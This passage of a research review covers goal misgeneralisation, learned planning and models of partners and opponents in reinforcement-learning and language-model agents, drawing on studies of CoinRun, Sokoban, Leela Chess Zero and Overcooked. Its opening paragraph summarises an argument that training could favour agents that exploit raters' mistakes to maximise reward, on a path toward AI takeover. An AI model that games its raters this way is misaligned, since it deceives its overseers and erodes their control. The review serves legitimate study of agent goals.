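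Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) gives a reason to expect a closer match between an agent's goal and reward. Because people who rate an AI's work make mistakes, an agent that does whatever gets a high rating collects more reward than one that does what the raters intended. Training should therefore favour the first agent, provided it understands how its training works. In the two-weight example, moving the food around would weaken the agent's tendency to go to the corner. If training varied everything that can be separated from reward, reward itself would be the only goal that always matched it. Whether training gets that far depends on how much reward the agent already collects by pursuing simpler goals. If it collects nearly all of it, there is little left to drive a change.

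Turner's argument therefore doesn't rule out agents that pursue reward. It does mean that knowing the reward isn't enough to know the goal.

### Running past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from a failure of ability, such as falling into a pit.

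The two-weight example predicts a tie between coin and position, but the agents followed position. One likely reason is that they see only the part of the level around them, so the coin is off the screen most of the time, while moving right helps at almost every step. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agents reached it much more often.

In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys were plentiful and chests were few, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. Evolution similarly left people with habits that are no longer useful, such as a taste for sugar.

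Saying that an agent "wants to reach the end of the level" ascribes a goal to it. The agent may represent the end as a destination, or it may only have a habit of moving right. Finding out which is true requires examining its internals.

### The cheese channels

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023) examined a network from the misgeneralisation study that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

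The network processes a picture of the maze in channels, which are grids of activations that roughly keep the picture's layout. About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels with high activations at the cheese's location, which moved when the cheese moved. Raising a single activation in one of these channels, at a spot corresponding to another square, could draw the mouse to that square even though the cheese stayed where it was. The researchers also recorded how adding cheese changed the activations. When they subtracted that change during play, the mouse behaved much as if there were no cheese.

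Researchers can decode the network's representation of where the cheese is, and the network uses that representation. Control over the network was only partial, because the information was spread redundantly over several channels and the network was still drawn towards the top right. Mini, Turner and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one prevails.

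It is less clear that the cheese goal is human-like. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the actual path. A hungry person who knew the maze would care only about the path. The mouse's behavior seems closer to an attraction to nearby cheese than to a goal as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe it, where people weigh the reward against the effort of getting there.

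### How a Sokoban agent plans

Sokoban requires more than moving towards a target. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board, and because it can't pull, pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues investigated whether a model-free agent, which has no built-in simulator of the game, plans its pushes. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

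Their agent has three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it updates all the layers three times, in steps the researchers call ticks. They probed each square for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction.** Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, in which direction will it be moving the next time?
- **Box push direction.** Will the agent push a box off this square again, and if so, which way will the next one go?

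Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended. A probe given only the 32 numbers for a square did far better than one given the raw board at that square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares greatly improved the raw-board probes but hardly helped the probes that used the 32 numbers, so the agent had apparently already combined the relevant information at each square.

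Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, and the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. During the first ticks and moves, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the first turned out to be blocked. In others, the agent changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows came to match more of its later actions.

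These pictures suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples. The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and an arrow vector to those at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

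| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

Each figure averages five probes over 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The random vectors' effects varied widely, so their averages are rough. Still, a habit of moving in some direction wouldn't explain the results, because the edit put an arrow only at the start of the long route and the agent worked out the rest. The probes also showed the new route in the agent's activations after the edit. Even if "never" works like a wall that the agent simply walks round, that wall exists only in the agent's activations, so the agent is using them to decide where to go.

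The arrows also became decodable at about the point in training when the agent began to solve more levels if given time to wait. Bush and colleagues found similar planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The first agent's design helped, since its memory has the same layout as the board.

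Sokoban has no opponent. A chess player's plan has to allow for what someone else will do.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, as it chooses a move from a single pass over the position. Similar networks have achieved ratings above 2600 this way on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs. The network they studied learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so reward shaped it only indirectly.

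A strong chess player might find good moves by recognising patterns or by working out what happens next. To find cases where recognition wasn't enough, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a much smaller network doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. These three half-moves are Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move.

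The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues patched these one square at a time, replacing them with activations from a nearly identical position in which the winning move no longer worked. They chose the change in position so that the smaller network hardly reacted to it. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the *third* half-move ends reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the square the researchers had changed and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. In the example, the activations for h4 affect the choice of the knight move before the rook has moved there.

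Each attention head moves information between squares, using a weight for each ordered pair of squares to determine how much one receives from the other. A head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third half-move's destination to the first's. Setting that single weight to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

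Other heads follow the movements of one type of piece. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third half-move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking the information these heads moved out of the third half-move's destination square reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

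Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the best move two turns ahead. Given where Leela's first move ends, the probe predicted where its second would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network. Such high accuracy was possible because the test used puzzles with a single best line, a fairly obvious reply from the opponent, and an answer Leela gets right. The 92% figure therefore doesn't apply to ordinary positions, where Leela may not look ahead at all.

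### The opponent's reply

Patching the destination square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, though one might expect Leela to represent the reply because its own next move depends on it. In 83% of the puzzles, the reply captures the piece that has just moved, so both moves end on the same square. In the other puzzles, the reply's square showed no sign of a special role either.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to longer lines. Probes recovered information about the opponent's replies at the second and fourth half-moves. But patching showed no significant direct role, in any type of puzzle, for a reply that ended on a different square from the other moves in the line. Nobody has yet shown that Leela uses the information the probes recovered about such replies.

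The test may be unsuited to the question. Jenner and colleagues point out that hiding an opponent's best reply doesn't make one's own move look worse. If a player forgets that Black can recapture on g6, the knight move looks better. Patching measured how far the correct move's probability fell, so it could easily miss a representation whose main function is to warn of an opponent's reply. A better test would use positions where a tempting move fails to one reply, and check whether hiding that reply makes Leela play the move.

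What Leela represents here also falls short of a concept of an opponent. Its input already labels every piece as its own or the other side's, and the best reply depends only on the rules and the position, so Leela doesn't need to represent what a particular opponent knows or tends to overlook. The next section covers agents that face different partners or opponents and so have more reason to represent these things.

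Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh half-move, though the probe's accuracy there was low. The head that links the third half-move to the first also appears to carry information back from later half-moves. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, disturbing the squares of one line often made Leela favour the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

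### When the plan doesn't decide the move

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if the computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the solution ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

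Leela still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The same squares and the same attention weight mattered, and a probe identified the third half-move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. The solutions to the forgotten puzzles were usually risky. 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. Leela's later layers gave more weight to keeping its own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations to give those threats less weight, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

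They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. The 71.7% steering result supports this, but perhaps less strongly than it first appears. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, and in those there was no solution to override. Puzzles reward bold moves, so some of the benefit probably came from making Leela play more boldly.

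Leela's moves alone might suggest that it was trying to stay safe in these puzzles, but its estimates of who would win suggest that it was trying to win. The network makes these estimates through a separate output, which rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The training target did not favor safety here either. When the researchers ran the search that generates the targets, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Leela's preference for safety probably developed because quiet moves are usually good, much as running right usually led to the coin.

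### Goal-directedness in a language-model agent

Language-model agents receive their goals in words, so the goal is present in the input, but it may not direct their behaviour. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text, with walls and a goal square. The model saw the whole grid and chose one step at a time, reasoning in text before each step.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the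 key in 67.3% of runs. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that collected spare keys, but it may have a different cause. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully suppress this association.

Probes were trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network identified about 70–75% of the squares correctly. A linear probe's accuracy was only 39.1% on grids where the neural network reached 75.7%, so the information wasn't in an easily readable form. The reconstructions were blurry but placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

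These maps can help separate errors caused by bad information from errors caused by bad choices. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. This is consistent with an agent that pursues its goal using a slightly wrong map. However, some wrong steps would also be right on any slightly displaced map, and overall the model's steps fitted the real grid better than the reconstruction.

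Arghal and colleagues could also decode some of the model's upcoming steps from its activations. They decoded the next step with 41.5% accuracy before the model reasoned and 66.5% after. Accuracy for the next five steps together was higher before reasoning, when the best probe reached 7.3%. Random guessing would get 0.1%, though a simple rule such as "keep going the same way" would do better. So reasoning seems to make the next step clearer in the activations but the longer route less clear.

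It is still unclear whether the model uses these representations. When researchers patched in activations from a grid where the agent or goal had been moved, the model's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes had worked did not change its choices. The Sokoban evidence is much stronger, because researchers could redirect the agent using the directions the probe had learned.

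### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, turned the comparison between map and action into a measurement, using the same model on a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a door. They need an estimate $q(s)$ of how likely the agent thinks each state $s$ is, and an estimate $g(s,a)$ of how much it values the result of taking action $a$ there. The belief-action gap is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the best action for its own beliefs:

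$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a') \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a).$$

Suppose the agent gives 60% to being on square A and 40% to being on square B:

| | Value if on A | Value if on B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step up | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Step right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

If the agent steps right, the gap is 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16, which is the loss from acting against its beliefs. If it had known its square, it could have expected 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so its uncertainty accounts for a further loss of 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32.

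Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. A probe placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. So reasoning didn't appear to bring actions closer to beliefs by giving the model a better picture of the grid.

The size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which are rough. Okcu and colleagues inferred these values from the model's choices by inverse reinforcement learning. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. Part of the apparent failure to act on beliefs could therefore be an error in the estimated values.

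Other evidence doesn't depend on those values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose an action immediately. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The preferred action changed during the reasoning in 682 cases, but the accuracy of the model's answers about its current situation in the grid changed in only 14 of them.

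Editing the reasoning text changed the model's choice far more often than editing its activations. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice made it switch in every case where its eventual choice had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Steering the activations produced the intended action 3.6% of the time, no better than a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 fragments of reasoning text worked in only 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues note that these failures don't show that the model ignores the information in its activations. So far, though, nobody has found a reliable way to control this agent's choices except by editing its written reasoning. Researchers have reported a similar gap for beliefs about opponents, which the section on language models and other minds covers.

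### Training agents to act on what they state

Different training might close a gap that arises in training. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images and text, using tasks that require gathering evidence before answering. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time. Before each action, it writes down which answers are still possible. Untrained agents often wrote that several answers were still possible and then guessed anyway.

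Ordinary training rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer based on evidence, which makes this hard to correct. When Sin and colleagues trained models on final answers alone, the models got worse on average. But the simulator tracks exactly what the evidence supports at each step, so the researchers based each action's reward on that instead. If cups 2 and 4 remain, lifting another cup scores about 0, and naming cup 4 scores about −7, even if the cylinder is there.

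Training improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of tasks, by 17.1% on average. It mainly changed when the agents stopped gathering evidence and answered. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own note still listed several possible answers, untrained agents answered 3–68% of the time, depending on the model and task, while trained agents did so 0.1–2.2% of the time. The trained agents' notes were not consistently more accurate, and they gathered about as much evidence per step as untrained agents.

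The reward did not depend on the notes, but each update adjusted the whole turn, note and action together. An agent could therefore have become more consistent by learning to list a single answer whenever it was about to guess. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also learned to wait for evidence. According to the simulator's record, the share of episodes in which they answered with enough evidence rose from 8% to 51% on the first set of tasks, from 0.4% to 12% on the second, and from 36% to 74% on the third. To test whether the note itself guides the decision, an experimenter could change "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" before the agent acts and see whether it stops lifting cups.

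## Opponents and partners in agents trained by reward

When researchers want an agent to take account of its opponents, they often build that ability in. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016), the agent has a separate network just for processing what it observes of the opponent. The program in *DouZero+* (2022), which plays the card game DouDizhu, includes a model trained to predict how many cards of each rank the next player holds. We would learn little from finding a representation of the opponent inside such a program, because its designers put one there. Agents trained only on reward for the task are a better test of whether concepts of other agents form by themselves.

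### A network that only predicts others

A model built specifically to predict other agents is still a useful standard for comparison. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a network that is given an agent's past episodes on small grids and predicts what the same agent will do on a new grid. One part of ToMnet condenses the past episodes into a short list of numbers that represents the agent's character. Another part condenses the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action and which object it will take.

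ToMnet learned to distinguish an agent's preference for an object from the effort of reaching it, much as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say people do. Some of the agents it observed received a large penalty for every step, so they usually took the nearest object. If one of them had gone out of its way to fetch a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object from anywhere on the grid. ToMnet's prediction was less certain when the agent had taken the nearest object, since distance alone could explain that choice.

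ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne task. The agents could see only the squares around them, and had to visit a particular square before taking their favourite object. Occasionally the objects changed places just as the agent reached that square. An agent too far away to see the change behaved as if the objects had not moved, and ToMnet predicted this even though its own input showed the whole grid. It did so even when its training had included no such changes, although it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agents.

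So an ordinary network can learn to predict behaviour that rests on a false belief. But ToMnet never acts, it sees everything, and its training directly penalises wrong predictions about others. An agent trained by reward also has to play the game, often sees less, and benefits from predicting others only when doing so increases its reward.

### Intentions or distances

The agents that Matiisen and colleagues trained to cover three landmarks had no such help. Probes could still predict a partner's final landmark from an agent's first hidden layer, with 50–70% accuracy in the 2018 paper and 55–80% in the journal version. Both versions describe this as information about the partner's intentions.

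The probes may be picking up only information about distances. These agents have no memory, and each observation consists of 14 numbers that give the agent's own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but not the other agents' velocities. A partner on its way to a distant landmark therefore looks the same as one at the same spot heading somewhere closer, and the agent can't represent the difference. It can work out which landmark is nearest to the partner, and Matiisen and colleagues suggest this is why the probes beat guessing even at the first step of an episode.

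That the hidden layer did better than the observation doesn't rule this out. Put the partner at 0 on a line, with landmark A at position $a$ and landmark B at position $b$:

| $a$ | $b$ | Nearer landmark | $\lvert b\rvert - \lvert a\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | B | −2 |
| −1 | −3 | A | 2 |
| −3 | −1 | B | −2 |

No linear probe of $a$ and $b$ can classify all four cases correctly. The two A cases average to (0, 0), and so do the two B cases, so a probe that gives positive scores to one pair can't give negative scores to the other. But units in these networks output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four such units can compute the positive parts of $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$. The first two outputs add up to $\lvert a\rvert$ and the last two to $\lvert b\rvert$, so a linear probe of the four outputs can find the nearer landmark by subtracting one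 sum from the other.

A layer of 128 units with arbitrary weights would do some of this without training. Matiisen and colleagues compared their probes with probes of the observation, the actions and random noise, but not with probes of an untrained network, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from training.

Probe accuracy also stayed below 100% at the end of the episodes, when the partners had almost reached their landmarks. The researchers think this is because an agent only needs to track whether its own target landmark is free, not which partner is going to which of the others. If so, the agent's distinction is narrower than the one the probe tested for. It would be enough to track whether any partner is closer to the agent's target landmark than the agent is.

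### Agents that fit only their training partners

The agents' trouble with partners that always go to the same landmark is an example of co-adaptation: during training, they had adapted to one another's habits. Matiisen and colleagues tried three remedies, and measured how often the group covered all three landmarks:

| Training | With training partners | With fixed-landmark partners |
|---|---|---|
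| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| One network controls all three agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Agents' order shuffled every episode | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Several versions of each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |

Shuffling seems to have almost closed the gap, but the two columns measure different things. The fixed-landmark partners always reach their landmarks, so the right-hand column is the success rate of one agent. In the left-hand column, all three agents have to succeed. Matiisen and colleagues say that when a group failed, it was usually because one agent missed its landmark. If that was true of all the failures, each shuffled agent succeeded in about

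$$1 - \frac{0.57}{3} = 81\%$$

of episodes with its training partners, and in only 40% with partners that always did their part.

Some of that drop may come from collisions rather than from a failure to recognise which landmark is free. The average number of collisions rose about tenfold, from 0.49 to 4.93, when shuffled agents played with the fixed-landmark partners, which go straight to their landmarks. The shuffled agents may have learned to rely on partners that get out of the way.

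Training several versions of each agent gave the agents more varied partners but didn't help, because the versions of each agent still developed favourite landmarks. Co-adaptation has persisted in later work. In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026), agents earned average returns of 14 to 17 with familiar partners and −1 to −20 with unfamiliar ones.

### An opponent's strategy

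Memory and a wide range of opponents should help with both problems. In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a recurrent network with 128 units to play matching pennies against 310 programmed opponents. Some repeated a fixed pattern of up to six choices. Others chose at random, with odds that depended on recent choices and results. The rest detected and exploited biases in the network's play. The opponent changed every 150 rounds without warning, and the network received only its own last choice and whether it had won.

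The network adapted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds. Ostrow and colleagues also tested it on 193 strategies from five other classes, such as opponents that copied what the network had played a few rounds earlier. It did about as well against each class as a network trained on that class alone.

A linear classifier reading the network's hidden state identified the type of a training opponent with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. An opponent's strategy, unlike a partner's nearest landmark, isn't visible in any single observation, so the network must have accumulated this information over many rounds. An untrained recurrent network might also retain some of it, but the classifier became accurate over the same 20 rounds in which the trained network's play improved, as we would expect if the network was using the information.

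Ostrow and colleagues then replaced the part of the hidden state that the classifier reads with the values for a different type of opponent, and the network's winnings fell to the level of random play. The edited directions were at right angles to the one that directly sets the network's choice, so the edit could affect the choice of heads or tails only through the network's later computation.

This is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the opponent, but the researchers report no control in which they edited the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. Simply damaging the network would probably also reduce its winnings to random level. If every opponent preferred either heads or tails, a network that mistook one kind for the other would do worse than random, because it would keep choosing the wrong side. Ostrow and colleagues' opponents were rarely exact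 opposites, so the effects of mistaking one for another might well average out to random-level winnings. The evidence would be stronger if the edited network switched to the strategy that suits the substituted opponent.

The network treated most unfamiliar opponents as familiar ones. For 129 of the 193 new strategies, its hidden state ended up close to its state for a training opponent. For another 42, its hidden state wasn't close to the state for any training opponent or for the best-fitting member of a known class. Ostrow and colleagues tentatively suggest that in these cases the network was combining what it had learned about several opponents.

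One of the new classes was a two-armed bandit, in effect a slot machine with two levers, whose odds changed every 50 to 75 rounds. The network adapted to the bandit as it did to the other classes. As with the player and the coin, nothing in its training favored treating a machine with levers as a different kind of thing from an opponent.

### Who should chop and who should serve

The most thorough study of partners is *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025). It uses Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn reward for every soup they deliver. The two tasks are putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup.

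The researchers gave each partner its own speed at each of two tasks by making it wait between actions. During training, the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 time steps, drawn separately for each task. The agent could see the kitchen but not the wait times, and it had an extra action that set which task the partner worked on. If a partner waits one step when preparing ingredients and nine when serving, the agent should have it prepare ingredients, but it has to learn this by watching the partner.

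The agent was a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, trained on task reward with no extra objective for modelling partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared it with three others:

- a network without memory;
- a recurrent network that trained with only one partner;
- a recurrent network that trained with all the partners but couldn't set their task.

In tests with new partners, whose waits were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, the main agent produced more soup than the network without memory or the one-partner network. Its partners also spent more of their time on whichever task they were faster at. The new waits were mostly between or just outside the old ones, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation, but the agent clearly wasn't relying on one partner's habits.

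### What the probes found

The researchers then recorded the hidden states of the three recurrent networks while they worked with 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode, linear probes for the partner's speeds did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. In all three networks, accuracy rose as the episode went on. It was highest for the main agent, lower for the network that had trained with only one partner, and lowest for the network that couldn't set its partner's task.

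Random numbers are a very weak baseline, and the study doesn't include an untrained network, though the other training conditions partly make up for this. The one-partner network had the same design and saw the same kitchens, but distinguishing fast partners from slow ones never helped it during training. Anything the probe recovers from it is probably a by-product of tracking the kitchen. The main agent's advantage over this network is therefore better evidence of learned partner modelling than its advantage over random numbers.

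The phrase "only when it matters" in the paper's title refers to the comparison with the network that couldn't set tasks. The result agrees with the theory of which situations an agent can merge, since a partner's speed matters less to an agent that can't do much about it. Mon-Williams and colleagues mention a similar effect. When they made the agent itself faster, it settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on the partner.

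However, the conditions also differ in ways that affect the probe. The main agent usually puts its partner on the task the partner is faster at, and its hidden state is likely to reflect that assignment. A probe could then infer a lot about the partner's speeds from the assignment. The result would still show that the agent had information about the speeds, because it needed that to assign the right task, but the probe might be detecting a decision instead of an estimate of ability. The network without control over tasks makes no such decision. Its partner also changed task only once, apparently halfway through, so the partner's speed at the second task couldn't be observed before then. The researchers could remove both differences by fixing the partner's schedule in the test episodes and probing all the networks again.

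The probes' test episodes used new starting positions but the same 46 partners as the fitting episodes. The results therefore show that speeds can be decoded for those partners, but not that one probe works for partners it wasn't fitted to.

### When the partner changes

In a further experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner partway through half the training episodes, at an unpredictable time. They then tested the agent in 600-step episodes that began with a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. At step 300, a partner with the opposite abilities took over. Soup production fell, then recovered in all three kitchens tested, as the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. On a two-dimensional map, the agent's hidden state moved from the region typical of the old kind of partner to that of the new kind.

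So the agent keeps revising the representation after its first impressions, based on what it sees. This brings the representation much closer to a human concept of ability. The agent passes a test like the one with the half-speed rival on the grid, where the usual expectation about the other agent stops being true.

Wijmans and colleagues copied one blind navigator's final memory into another to show that it held usable spatial information. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a similar intervention, in which an agent would begin an episode with the hidden state from an earlier one, but they leave it to future work. The agent should do better if that memory is of the same partner. A mismatch would be even more informative. If an agent started with a memory of a partner who served quickly and then met a slow one, it should at first assign the slow partner to serving and correct the mistake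 later.

### Cooking blind

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could observe only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. They never saw their partners, who prepared ingredients and ranged from always acting sensibly to moving at random. With six new partners in each kitchen, these blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode. Blind agents that had trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and those without memory averaged 1.08.

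The researchers conclude that blind agents develop internal models of their partners. The scores show that memory and varied partners help, but the researchers report no probe of the blind agents' hidden states, and a simpler rule could explain the behaviour. An agent might try to collect a soup and, if it gets nothing, fetch the ingredients itself. That rule responds to the state of the pot, and it would work equally well if an unreliable conveyor belt supplied the ingredients. Each test partner also acted at random either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so the agent only had to distinguish very good help from very bad help.

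### An opponent's hidden cards

*IRumAI* examined whether an agent that plays Indian rummy infers which cards its opponent holds. Each player has 13 hidden cards and draws from either a face-down deck or a face-up pile. Unlike the model in *DouZero+*, the agent was not trained to predict the opponent's hand.

A linear probe of the agent's last shared layer ranked a card from the opponent's hand above a card from elsewhere 74.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the card counter. The probe's 13 highest-ranked cards included 47.2% of the hand, compared with 37.3% for the card counter. *IRumAI* presents this as a sign that the agent has learned from its opponent's choices.

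The record of play might explain the larger difference, because the card counter ignores which cards the opponent took from the face-up pile. Unless the opponent later discarded them, they are still in the hand. Say that 35 cards are unaccounted for, which gives a random guesser 13/35, or 37%, of the hand. If the opponent is known to hold three of them, a guesser who names those three and picks ten of the other 32 at random will capture

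$$\frac{3 + 10 \times \frac{10}{32}}{13} \approx 47\%.$$

So if opponents typically held about three cards they had taken in full view, knowing those cards would account for the whole improvement. The agent wouldn't have to remember them, because its input lists every card the opponent has taken from the pile. A probe of the raw input would show how much the network adds, and a fairer card counter would mark the known cards. The agent would be making a real inference if it predicted cards it hadn't seen. For example, an opponent who takes the seven of hearts probably holds the six or the eight.

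The agent wasn't trained purely by reward either, because it first learned to imitate a program that tracks its opponent's draws and discards. A version trained without imitation eventually played about as well, but *IRumAI* reports no separate probe of it, so we can't tell whether its opponent's cards were as easy to decode.

### What another agent can see

In experiments with chimpanzees, a lower-ranking animal got more food when its dominant rival couldn't see some of it. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Labash, Aru and colleagues turned these experiments into the grid task that Aru and colleagues later criticised. The agent earned 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant couldn't see it, lost 1,000 if the dominant could, and received a small penalty for every step.

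The researchers trained four kinds of agent. Two received the scene from their own point of view and two as a fixed map. Within each pair, one moved relative to the way it was facing, and the other by compass direction. Only the agent that both saw and moved from its own point of view learned the task well. It took the food in 93.4% of safe cases and left it alone in 99.3% of unsafe ones.

In three of the four kinds of agent, a linear probe could reliably recover whether the dominant saw the food, so at least two kinds had this information and still performed poorly. Labash and colleagues attribute the poor performance to difficulty turning what the agent sees into the right movement. Networks trained only to judge whether the dominant could see the food learned faster when they received a fixed map, although that was not the easiest form of input to act on.

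Aru and colleagues' objection that the agent could succeed from the geometry alone is particularly strong here, because the program computes the dominant's field of view and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent can therefore learn from the reward whether it judged the view correctly, without the dominant doing anything. A motion sensor that covered half the room and triggered a penalty would have trained the agent in the same way. Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that the agent behaves as if it knew what another can see, but only after thousands of episodes of the same task, whereas the chimpanzees had no training on it.

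### Beliefs and lasting individuals

Agents trained by reward can represent several things that belong to the human concept of another agent, though with very uneven evidence:

| What the agent represents | Decodable? | Used? | Works in new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner's likely target (Matiisen and colleagues) | Yes, perhaps partly without training | Not tested by intervention | Poorly, with partners of fixed habits |
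| An opponent's strategy (Ostrow and colleagues) | Yes | Probably, though without a control edit | Yes, against five new classes |
| A partner's abilities (Mon-Williams and colleagues) | Yes, and more so where they matter | Behaviour fits, no intervention | Yes, within the same game |
| An opponent's hidden cards (*IRumAI*) | Yes, perhaps from the public record | Not tested | Not tested |
| What another can see (Labash and colleagues) | Yes | Behaviour fits, no intervention | Only within the training task |

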